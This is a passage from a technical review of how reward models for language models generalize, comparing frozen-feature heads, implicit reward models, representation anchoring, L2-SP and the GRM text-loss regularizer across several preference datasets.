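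3. Take the inner product of the hidden state with each of these 256 directions, and train a small nonlinear head to turn the results into a score.

SparseRM's head has about 130,000 weights. The fine-tuned reward models it was compared with, which used LoRA on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had between 39 and 108 million trainable parameters. Each model was trained on about 1,000 examples per task. SparseRM had the highest accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and beat most of the fine-tuned models on two safety datasets, SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming.

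Most of this success seems to come from the frozen features rather than the autoencoder. The following table gives the head's accuracy with three kinds of input, all from the same layer of the same backbone.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| 256 random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

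A head on the whole hidden state did at least as well as SparseRM. Using random directions lowered SparseRM's accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, so preference information in these tasks must be spread widely through the hidden state. The tasks are also narrow, with accuracies above 90%, so the results are weak evidence of how well frozen features would support a general reward model trained on a dataset as mixed as Unified-Feedback.

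These accuracies are all in-distribution. To test the reward models on shifted text, Liu and colleagues had a language model write new pairs of responses, used each reward model to discard the pairs it ranked in the wrong order, and trained the language model on the rest. The safety scores below are the share of 1,000 held-out pairs on which the trained language model gave the better response a higher probability. The TruthfulQA score is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

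| Reward model used as filter | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Frozen, whole hidden state | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Frozen, SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the selected directions generalize better than whole hidden states. The evidence for this is weak, because the gaps between those two rows are 1.2 points or less and the standard error of each safety score is 1.3 to 1.6 points. The table does show that, with about 1,000 training examples, an ordinary head on a frozen backbone did as well as a fine-tuned reward model on text that a language model had newly written. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results for small amounts of training data.

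*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on frozen vision-language features made a strong reward model, but that higher accuracy on preference benchmarks does not necessarily produce better best-of-n choices. Retraining the head on verified outputs from the policy improved its choice of image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The backbone was frozen throughout, so feature distortion can't explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. The cause must be the comparisons used to train the head.

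### When the features have to be learned

A head can only combine what its backbone provides. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, worked out what errors in the features cost once a developer optimizes a policy against the reward. Their theory uses a single-index model, in which the true reward depends on the input x through a single hidden direction θ:

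r(x) = f(θ · x).

The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the labels are noisy scores rather than comparisons. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, trained in two stages. The first stage trains the neurons, emphasizing high-reward examples, while the output weights stay fixed at small values with random signs. The second stage freezes the neurons and fits the output weights to new data by regression.

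Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons align with θ in the first stage, provided that the weighting does not favour high rewards too strongly. If it does, a few high-scoring examples can dominate training before the network has learned the right direction. The output weights are random throughout this stage, so a random head does not by itself prevent a network from learning good features. The procedure then fits new output weights to the learned features, a step that ordinary reward-model training lacks.

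The second result concerns the policy. If β is the coefficient on the KL penalty, the best policy for a reward r multiplies the starting policy's probability of x by a factor proportional to e^(r(x)/β). A smaller β means harder optimization. For a reward curve with ordinary rounded peaks, and with examples weighted by their observed rewards, the bound on the value lost through learning errors is proportional to

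C · [ β^(−1.75) · (1/N + ε) + β^(−1.375) · (δT)^(−1/4) ].

Here ε measures how far the learned directions are from θ, T is the number of examples in the second stage, and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. C measures how poorly the second-stage data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one.

If C stays the same, halving β multiplies the first term by 3.4 and the second by 2.6. Offsetting the second term's growth would take about 45 times as many examples. Adding second-stage examples cannot reduce the first term, because they change only the output weights. Similarly, the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' frozen model stopped rising after 40,000 comparisons. In a real reward model, errors that are tolerable on a fixed test set could therefore become harmful under strong optimization, and training with a frozen backbone cannot correct the ones that lie in its features.

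The analysis does not compare frozen pretrained features with fine-tuned ones. Its neurons start from random directions, so there is no pretrained knowledge for training to damage. The bound is also an upper limit on the loss rather than a prediction of its actual value.

### Reward models with no new head

Implicit reward models offer a different test, because they add no new head at all. They compute the reward from the language model's own probabilities,

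r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, and β is now just a scaling constant. The two are identical at the start, so every response begins with a reward of zero. If a random head were the main reason that reward models fail on unfamiliar text, implicit models should generalize better than explicit ones, which score a response with a linear head.

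Earlier studies had found the opposite. Razin, Lin and colleagues tried to explain why in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* One existing explanation was that an implicit model has a harder job, because raising the reward of a correct response also makes the model more likely to write it. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 graphs, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it did not generate a single valid route.

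Their own explanation comes from following a single training step. Suppose the hidden states stay fixed and the model trains on a prompt x with responses y_c and y_r, giving y_c a probability p of winning. With learning rate s, the explicit reward of any other prompt and response (x′, y′) changes by

s(1 − p) · φ(x′, y′) · [φ(x, y_c) − φ(x, y_r)].

The words in y′ affect its reward only through its hidden state, so if a paraphrase of the chosen response has a similar hidden state, its reward rises too.

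An implicit model instead learns through its output matrix, which has a separate row for each token. If "yes" is the chosen one-word answer and "no" the rejected one, training changes only the rows for those two words. The difference in reward between "sure" and "never" stays at zero however long training lasts, so the model can't rank them. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 50% on unseen one-token answers, even if its hidden states represent the answers' meaning perfectly. An explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin linear head for the training data would.

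With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Each pairing of a token in the training response with a token in the new response contributes to the change in the new response's reward. Matching tokens push that reward in the same direction as the training response's, but different tokens that fit the same context can push it the other way. Raising the reward of one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

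To test this, Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer agreement over disagreement, using 80 prompts and a few handwritten answers. Chosen answers included "A truthful reply is yes" and rejected ones included "My judgement: no". When they reworded the answers but kept the meaning, explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. They trained all the parameters, so the effect also occurs without the fixed hidden states that the theory assumes.

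They then trained six language models with one to eight billion parameters on real preference data. The table gives average accuracy. "New wording" means paraphrased or translated responses for models trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and a different set of mathematics comparisons for those trained on RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
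| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New domain (mathematics, code) | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New domain (chat, code) | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models handled new wording better in both settings. But after training on UltraFeedback, implicit models were almost ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, a gap many times larger than the variation between training runs. The last row is less informative because both kinds of model scored close to chance.

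### Is the random head the main cause?

The results on new wording count against a simple version of the distortion claim. Reward models with a new head ranked reworded responses better than models without one, and the proposed reason is that a linear head directly uses the structure in the hidden states. If starting from a random head had badly damaged that structure, these models should have had more trouble ranking paraphrases. Some damage is still possible, since their accuracy fell by 8.7 points when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the UltraFeedback responses.

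The new-domain results fit the feature-distortion explanation better. Moving from chat to mathematics and code resembles the shifts on which Kumar and colleagues saw fine-tuning fail, and there the implicit models, which have no new head, were clearly better. But the two kinds of reward model differ in more than how the head is initialized. An implicit model adds up evidence from every token and subtracts a reference score, while an explicit model uses one hidden state. Razin and colleagues found that neither of these differences explained the implicit models' general weakness, and they leave the cause of their advantage in new domains to future work.

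A third kind of reward model in their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the head. It prompts the language model to judge whether a response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Like an explicit model, it scores the whole response, but it uses the pretrained output layer instead of a new one. It also ranked every paraphrased answer correctly in the agreement test, and it was more robust to new wording than implicit models on the real data. The explicit models' advantage on new wording therefore does not depend on a new head and seems to come from scoring a hidden state that represents the whole response.

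None of these comparisons changes only the head's starting point. Comparing LP-FT with ordinary fine-tuning would, but Yang and colleagues did not include LP-FT among their baselines. If feature distortion from the randomly initialized head causes much of the OOD error, LP-FT should be more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar preference pairs.

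## How far do hidden states drift in training, and does holding them in place help?

LP-FT protects pretrained features by giving the head a good starting point. A developer can instead start from a random head and add a penalty that grows as the hidden states move away from their pretrained values. Le, Cao and colleagues tested such a penalty on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, published in May 2026. The penalty raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points over 24 tests on unfamiliar preference data. Nearly half of the total gain came from two tests that used the model and training data on which the researchers had tuned the penalty.

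### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Le and colleagues studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's outputs, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. They split each training set in half and trained a small reward model, the teacher, on one half with the dataset's own labels. They then used the teacher to estimate, for each pair of responses in the other half, the probability that one was better, and trained a larger reward model, the student, to match those probabilities. The teachers had 1 billion (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen) parameters, and the students had 8 billion. All were trained with LoRA.

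Le and colleagues tested every student on held-out comparisons from its own training set and on two other datasets of the same kind, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The helpfulness datasets are HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful (the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF), and the harmlessness datasets are Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. Datasets of the same kind still differ in several ways, so it's unclear which difference causes a fall in accuracy between them. For example, the preferred response averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, while human annotators labeled the other two helpfulness datasets. Le and colleagues don't claim that representation drift is the only cause of the fall in accuracy.

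Three scores compare the student with its teacher:

- The weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset, so it is an ID gain.
- The absolute OOD gain (AOG) is the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset.
- The net transfer score (NTS) is the AOG minus any shortfall of the student below its teacher on the training dataset.

The NTS matters for methods like SEAM, in which a strong teacher model writes rationales and a weak student model uses them to pick the labels. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, for an NTS of −5.72.

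### Measuring drift

Representation drift is any movement of the hidden states away from their pretrained values, whether or not it is harmful. Comparing two models' hidden states entry by entry can be misleading, because the models may encode the same information in different directions. Le and colleagues therefore used two similarity measures that ignore some of these differences.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models relate texts to one another. Each model has a table of similarities, which contains the inner product of every pair of its hidden states for the same set of texts, after subtracting the average hidden state. CKA is the cosine between the two tables and runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't change when all of a model's hidden states are rotated or multiplied by the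 same constant.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the directions in one model's hidden states that correlate most strongly with directions in another's. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that CCA treats two sets of hidden states as equivalent if an invertible linear map turns one into the other, so neither stretching nor rotation affects the result. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that linear CKA resembles CCA but gives more weight to the directions along which the hidden states vary most.

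Neither CKA nor CCA detects feature distortion reliably. In the two-axis example, fine-tuning raised the feature's weight on the familiar axis from 0.6 to 1.18 and left its weight on the new axis at 0.8. On inputs that vary only along the familiar axis, the new feature is a rescaled copy of the old one, so both measures equal 1 and show no drift. If the inputs vary equally along both axes, CKA is 0.89 and the CCA correlation is 0.95, although the network's prediction on the new axis is only half the true value.

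Le and colleagues compared the hidden states of students trained on HelpSteer3 with those of the original Llama model. Drift was concentrated in the middle and final layers, which are closer to the reward head. The penalty generally reduced it, and a stronger penalty reduced it more. In their discussion, they compare layers and training methods, but they don't say whether hidden states drifted further for familiar text than for unfamiliar text, which is the comparison needed to test the theory of feature distortion.

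### Large drift with little harm

A separate experiment shows that drift and damage can be only loosely connected. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further fine-tuned finished reward models on 1,000 pairs from a single subject. In one version, the labels favored harmful medical advice over sound advice. In a control version, both answers were medically sound and the labels favored the more polite one. They then measured the angle between the last-token hidden states of sound and harmful answers.

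In the Llama-based model, the angle shrank from about 28° to about 4° in both versions. On new pairs across eight subjects, the version trained on harmful labels preferred the harmful answer 88% of the time, compared with under 10% for the control. Training therefore reversed the first version's judgment but left the control's mostly intact, even though both drifted by almost the same amount.

The difference was a small rotation relative to the head. In the original model, the average hidden state for sound answers was 14.9° closer to the head's direction than the average for harmful answers. After training on politeness it was only 1.2° closer, and after training on harmful labels it was 1.0° to 1.4° farther away. A similarity measure would mostly reflect the shared movement of about 14° and could easily miss the two or three degrees that decided the ranking.

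These reward models already had trained heads, so the experiment does not test for damage from a random head. Puri and Prakash also ran most configurations only once.

### The anchoring penalty

Le and colleagues call their penalty representation anchoring. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and run it on the same text as the student. If a response has T tokens, h_t is the student's final-layer hidden state at token t, h_t⁰ is the frozen copy's, and d is the number of entries in each, the distance is

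D = (1/(T·d)) · Σ_t ‖h_t − h_t⁰‖².

The training loss is the preference loss plus a coefficient λ times the sum of D for the two responses in a pair. D excludes the prompt's tokens. The extra pass through the frozen copy made one representative training run about 14% longer. Scoring new text takes no extra computation because the copy is no longer needed.

With the chosen coefficient, λ = 0.0001, the penalty would add only 0.0002 to a preference loss that begins near 0.69 if every entry of every hidden state moved by 1. Each entry would have to move by about 7 for the penalty to add 0.01, so the penalty mainly discourages large movements.

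D also averages over the whole response, while the head uses only the last token's hidden state. In a response of 389 tokens, that state makes up 1/389 of the average. The penalty can therefore keep most hidden states near their old values and still leave the scored one fairly free to change.

The linear example shows why this could help. Suppose we extend it by adding λ(b − 0.6)² to the loss, where b is the feature's weight on the familiar axis and 0.6 is its pretrained value. This extension isn't a published result. With a weak penalty and a head that starts at zero, training first fits the data near b = 1.18, as before. It then moves through settings that fit the data equally well until b returns to 0.6 and the head reaches 2, where the network is correct on both axes. Training ends at the same place for any positive λ, but takes longer when λ is smaller.

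That result depends on good pretrained features. With the poorer starting feature considered earlier, the same penalty would move the network's prediction toward the one from linear probing, which was less accurate than the one from ordinary fine-tuning.

### How much anchoring is best?

The next table gives results for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, in percentage points above the teacher. The teacher scored 74.0% on HelpSteer3, 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful and 63.9% on UltraFeedback. L2-SP is a similar penalty on the model's weights.

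| Penalty | Strength | ID gain (HelpSteer3) | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Anchoring | 0.01 | 2.58 | 5.25 | 6.33 |
| Anchoring | 0.001 | 2.69 | 7.10 | 6.69 |
| Anchoring | 0.0001 | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| L2-SP | 0.001 | 2.30 | 5.63 | 7.33 |
| L2-SP | 0.0001 | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| L2-SP | 0.00001 | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 |

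The model with the strongest anchoring kept its hidden states closest to the pretrained ones but gained the least of the three anchored models. In the linear example, where the features are perfect, a stronger penalty is never worse. Llama's features, however, evidently had to change for this task, which is consistent with the low in-distribution accuracy of Yang and colleagues' frozen Gemma model.

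Other evidence points the same way. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, trained reward heads on a frozen Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with four options, the head picked the right answer 46.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the model's own token probabilities. The model could clearly use information that the new head failed to get from the final hidden state. (On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the head did better than the probabilities.)

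Le and colleagues chose λ = 0.0001 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons, then kept it for every other dataset and for Qwen. The procedure is fair and developers could follow it, since it needs no labels from the unfamiliar datasets. But 0.0001 was the smallest value they tried. Accuracy rose each time they lowered λ and must fall again somewhere between 0.0001 and zero, so the best λ could be smaller than 0.0001.

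They also tried anchoring layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. On the Llama model, this cut the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 8.19 to 4.42 points and raised the gain on UltraFeedback from 7.93 to 8.22. Across three combinations of model and training set, anchoring the final layer did better in eight of nine comparisons.

### Simpler ways to limit fine-tuning

If anchoring works only because it restricts training, a cruder restriction should work just as well. Le and colleagues tested four alternatives, again training Llama on HelpSteer3.

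| Method | ID gain (HelpSteer3) | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Interpolation with pretrained weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

The HelpSteer3 test has only 915 pairs, so each accuracy on it has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with about 1 point on the other two tests. The differences between models are somewhat more reliable than these errors imply, because every model was tested on the same pairs, but most of the gaps in the ID column are still too small to rank the methods.

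**Interpolation** scales down the LoRA update of a student that has finished plain training. The table shows results for keeping 75% of the update. Keeping half cut accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 56.8%, and keeping a quarter left the model close to guessing on all three datasets, probably because the head was fitted to the fully updated hidden states and no longer matched them once they moved partway back. Interpolation differs from averaging several fine-tuned models because that average doesn't include the pretrained model.

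**Early stopping** keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out comparisons from the training dataset. Its improvement over plain training was about a third of anchoring's on Anthropic Helpful and almost half on UltraFeedback. This is unexpected given the linear worked example, where OOD predictions improve until training ends. Kumar and colleagues' theorem allows it, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on OOD error, and the actual error can still rise late in training. The student may also have learned the teacher's mistakes in its last passes over the data, which the theory doesn't cover. The improvement isn't reliable, since with Qwen early stopping did worse than plain training on all three datasets.

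**A lower LoRA rank** lets the update change the weights in fewer directions. Halving the rank from 16 to 8 helped Llama on both unfamiliar datasets but made Qwen more than three points worse on each.

**L2-SP** comes from Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, which for a pretrained network means pulling it away from what it has learned. L2-SP pulls toward the pretrained weights instead. If w is the vector of backbone weights, w⁰ its pretrained value and v the new output layer, the penalty is

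(α/2)‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖v‖².

The new layer has no pretrained weights, so it gets ordinary weight decay. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior belief that good weights lie near the pretrained ones. Li and colleagues describe early stopping as an implicit version of the same prior. They developed the penalty for image classifiers and recommended it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning.

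L2-SP penalizes changes to the weights, while anchoring penalizes changes to the hidden states of the training responses. Two weight changes of equal size get the same L2-SP penalty, even if one barely affects the hidden states and the other transforms them. Anchoring allows large weight changes that have little effect on the training responses' hidden states, including ones that might affect other text.

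Le and colleagues conclude that anchoring gives a better overall balance. On Anthropic Helpful, anchoring beat L2-SP by 8.19 to 4.16, but 4.16 was the lowest of L2-SP's results at three penalty strengths, and a weaker penalty reached 6.16. The results show no consistent trend as the strength changes, which suggests a good deal of noise. Averaged over the two unfamiliar datasets, plain training gained 3.1 points, L2-SP 6.5 to 6.9 and anchoring 8.1, so a penalty on the weights achieved at least two-thirds of anchoring's improvement over plain training.

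### Results across all the datasets

The results for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 are unusually favorable to anchoring. It beat plain training by 6.7 points on Anthropic Helpful, 3.1 on UltraFeedback, and an average of about 0.6 on the other 22 OOD tests. It was ahead in roughly three-quarters of all 24 tests.

Its clearest failure was with Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 2.61 points below its much smaller teacher, while the plain student almost matched it. Strengthening the penalty to 0.01 widened the gap to 5.1 points. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also scored 1.0 point below the teacher, so part of the problem is that HelpSteer3 prepares a model poorly for Anthropic Helpful. Yet the SEAM student, which had the same backbone but different labels, scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, almost 11 points more than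 the anchored student, but only 64.2% on HelpSteer3.

Le and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on the labels of each test dataset, to estimate the highest accuracy a student could reach on that dataset. The next table shows how far, on average, models trained on a different dataset fell short of that accuracy.

| Training on the source dataset | Average OOD shortfall (points) |
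|---|---|
| Teacher's labels, plain | 6.37 |
| Teacher's labels, anchored | 5.45 |
| Dataset's own labels, plain | 5.22 |

Replacing the dataset's own labels with the teacher's lowered performance by 1.15 points, and anchoring recovered 0.92 of them. The remaining 5.22 points are also the gap between an ordinary reward model, trained without anchoring or weak labels, and one trained on the target dataset.

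Ordinary reward models start with a random head, as the students do, so feature distortion should affect them too. If anchoring repaired much of that damage, the anchored students might have outperformed the ordinary models despite being trained on worse labels, but they were ahead in only about half of the tests. A simpler explanation for why anchoring helps the students is that it stops them from copying the teacher's errors too closely. Le and colleagues didn't anchor a model trained on a dataset's own labels, which would have shown whether anchoring helps ordinary reward models.

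The linear-probe test described earlier supports a benefit in the features themselves. Fitting a new head to the plain Llama student with HelpSteer3's own labels raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful only from 54.4% to 55.1%, so a head that had learned from bad labels can't explain most of the student's deficit there. The anchored student reached 60.0% on the same probe, but a student trained without anchoring, using an extra loss that encourages confident predictions, came close at 59.0%. Le and colleagues also don't report the probe's accuracy on the untouched pretrained model, so the gap between the plain and anchored students could mean that the plain student lost useful information or that the anchored student gained some.

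### Penalties in other reward models

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović used a penalty toward the initial weights two years earlier. Their method, Direct Preference Heads, adds a reward head to a language model that continues to write text, so that one model can both produce answers and choose among them. They worried that training the head would damage the model's writing. At every step they therefore moved each weight back toward its initial value θ₀:

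θ ← θ − βs(θ − θ₀),

where s is the learning rate and β is 0.5. The learning rate peaked at 0.000003 and decayed over 23,040 steps. With those settings, the pull would undo only about 2% of a weight change made at the start of preference training. They report no run without the penalty, and such a weak pull probably contributed little to the method's results.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, tested a penalty on movement in the last token's hidden state alone. They generated responses that a reward model scored wrongly, then fine-tuned the model on only those examples to correct it. On a safety dataset, fine-tuning without the penalty cut accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%. With the penalty, accuracy was 52.3%, or about four more correct pairs out of 512. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together kept accuracy at 67.0%. (As printed, their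 formula would reward movement instead of penalizing it, presumably because of a misplaced sign.) They caution that they tried only this form of penalty. The new examples were also chosen to contradict the model's existing scores, which is a harsher test than ordinary preference data.

Staying close to the pretrained weights can also be harmful when the training data come from another model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined how a student language model picks up a teacher's hidden bias, such as a fondness for cats, from seemingly unrelated data. With 10,000 examples, students using LoRA at rank 128 or 256 barely acquired the bias. With a well-tuned penalty on the size of the LoRA weights, they acquired it about as strongly as an unpenalized student of rank 8, or more so. LoRA's update starts at zero, so shrinking it pulls the model back toward its pretrained state,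 much as L2-SP does. Anchoring might therefore filter out a teacher's random labelling errors and still strengthen a systematic bias, although these experiments used language models, not reward models.

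## Does keeping the language-model head and its loss make a better reward model?

Anchoring penalizes any movement of the hidden states, even harmless movement. Yang and colleagues used a looser constraint. Their reward model keeps the original language-model head and continues learning to generate text while it learns to score, so its hidden states can move as long as they still support good next-token predictions. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by six to eight points on HHH-Alignment and by two to four on MT-Bench. Later tests by other teams had mixed results. In one, the same kind of loss helped a reward model with eight billion parameters but hurt one with three billion.

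### Two heads on one backbone

Yang and colleagues call their design the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). The new reward head sits next to the language-model head, and both read the same hidden states. Training minimizes

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_reg.

L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the reward head's scores. L_reg is a loss on the probabilities that the language-model head gives to the responses in the preference data, so the method needs no extra text. The weight α is 0.01 for the default reward head, which has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and 0.001 for a variant with a linear head. Scoring new text requires only the reward head.

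The language-model head starts from its pretrained weights, so unlike the randomly initialized reward head, it fits the features from the first step. The text loss trains hidden states to predict the next token, but the score comes from the hidden state of the response's last token, which has no next token to predict during training. The text loss can therefore affect that state only by changing the backbone weights that all the tokens share.

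### From an adversary to a text loss

Yang and colleagues motivate the text loss with an imaginary adversary, a policy π that seeks high scores while staying close to a reference model π_ref. A robust reward model should fit the comparisons and also leave this policy little to gain. They therefore minimize

L_reward + γ · max over π of J,

where J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and γ sets how much the adversary counts. The derivation then runs as follows.

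1. The adversary's best policy has a known formula, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Putting this into J leaves only the average of β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. It can therefore be averaged over any set of responses. Yang and colleagues choose a "calibration policy" whose responses have an average reward of zero. The adversary's best result then equals −β times the average of log[π*/π_ref] over those responses.
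4. They split L_reward into two parts with weights 1 − α and α, and replace the rewards in the second part using step 2. Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons.

After dropping a term that doesn't depend on the reward, the objective is

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_DPO(π*) − γβ · E_cal[log π*(y | x)].

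The derivation so far only rewrites the original problem. Yang and colleagues then make two substitutions, without proof, to reach GRM.

They first take the chosen responses in the dataset as the calibration policy. This turns the last term into the loss used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of good answers. The calibration policy was supposed to have an average reward of zero, but ordinary training doesn't give the chosen responses that average. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, so this can be fixed by requiring the chosen responses to average zero. Some rule like this is needed anyway, because otherwise the reward model could lower the adversary's result without limit by subtracting a constant from every score.

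With that rule, the SFT term can penalize scoring errors that the Bradley-Terry loss misses. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a good answer, a bad answer or gibberish, and β is 1. The reward model scores the good answer 1 and the bad one 0, so the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31. If it scores gibberish 0, the adversary's best policy gives the good answer with probability 0.58, and the SFT loss is 0.55. If it scores gibberish 5, that probability falls to 0.018 and the SFT loss rises to 4.0. The Bradley-Terry loss stays at 0.31 because gibberish never appeared in a comparison.

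The second substitution removes this protection because GRM replaces π* with the language-model head, which has its own weights. In the derivation, the reward fully determines π*, so raising the probability of the good answer means lowering the scores of other responses. The language-model head is connected to the reward head only through the shared hidden states, so it can give gibberish a tiny probability while the reward head still scores it 5. Yang and colleagues made this change because computing Z(x) would require scoring a vast number of possible responses.

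They also tried a version with no language-model head. It drops Z(x) and adds −log σ(r(x, y_c)), which pushes up the scores of chosen responses. With 40,000 pairs it didn't help overall, and with 400,000 it raised the average on RewardBench from 68.2% to 69.8%. This is weak evidence about the original objective, because Z(x) is the only part of that objective that involves unseen responses. Without it, the loss in the example above is the same whether gibberish scores 0 or 5.

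### How strong is the text loss?

Yang and colleagues tested three versions of L_reg. Let p_c and p_r be the probabilities that the language-model head gives to the whole chosen and rejected responses, and q_c and q_r the probabilities from a frozen copy of the base model. The losses are

DPO: −log σ(β log(p_c/q_c) − β log(p_r/q_r))

DPO without a reference: −log σ(β log(p_c/p_r))

SFT: −log σ(β log p_c),

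with β = 0.1. Removing the reference model saves memory, and the SFT version is the cheapest because it uses only the chosen response.

The SFT formula is unusual. The standard loss is the negative log-likelihood, N = −log p_c, without the sigmoid or β. In terms of N, GRM's version is log(1 + e^(βN)), which is almost exactly βN when βN is large. For a response of 200 tokens with an average loss of 1 per token, N is 200 and GRM's loss is 20.00. It is therefore a tenth of the standard loss, and a developer who switches to the standard loss should make α ten times smaller. (Very short answers are an exception. At N = 2, GRM's loss changes only about half as fast as βN.)

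The experimental results are consistent with this. With 40,000 training pairs, the standard loss reached 80.7% on HHH-Alignment at α = 0.001 but only 72.4% at α = 0.005. These settings correspond to α = 0.01 and 0.05 in the default version, which scored 78.7% at α = 0.01. The standard loss at 0.001 and the default version at 0.01 should behave almost identically, yet they differed by two points on HHH-Alignment and one on MT-Bench, so differences of that size between other versions of GRM are little evidence that one is better.

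Even at α = 0.01, the SFT loss for the 200-token response contributes 0.2 to the total, compared with a preference loss that starts near 0.69. The DPO loss also starts at 0.69, so at the same α it contributes only 0.007. Its gradient with respect to the chosen response's log-probability starts at half that of the SFT loss and shrinks as the language-model head learns the pair. Comparing DPO with SFT at the same α therefore partly means comparing a weak text loss with a strong one.

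### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

The next table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on Gemma 2B. The ensemble averages the scores of three ordinary reward models.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM, SFT | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
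| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

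GRM with the SFT loss beat the ordinary model on every test at every size. With 40,000 pairs, it was more accurate on both OOD tests than an ordinary model trained on 400,000. It also beat the ensemble everywhere except on MT-Bench at 400,000 pairs, where the ensemble was 0.3 points ahead.

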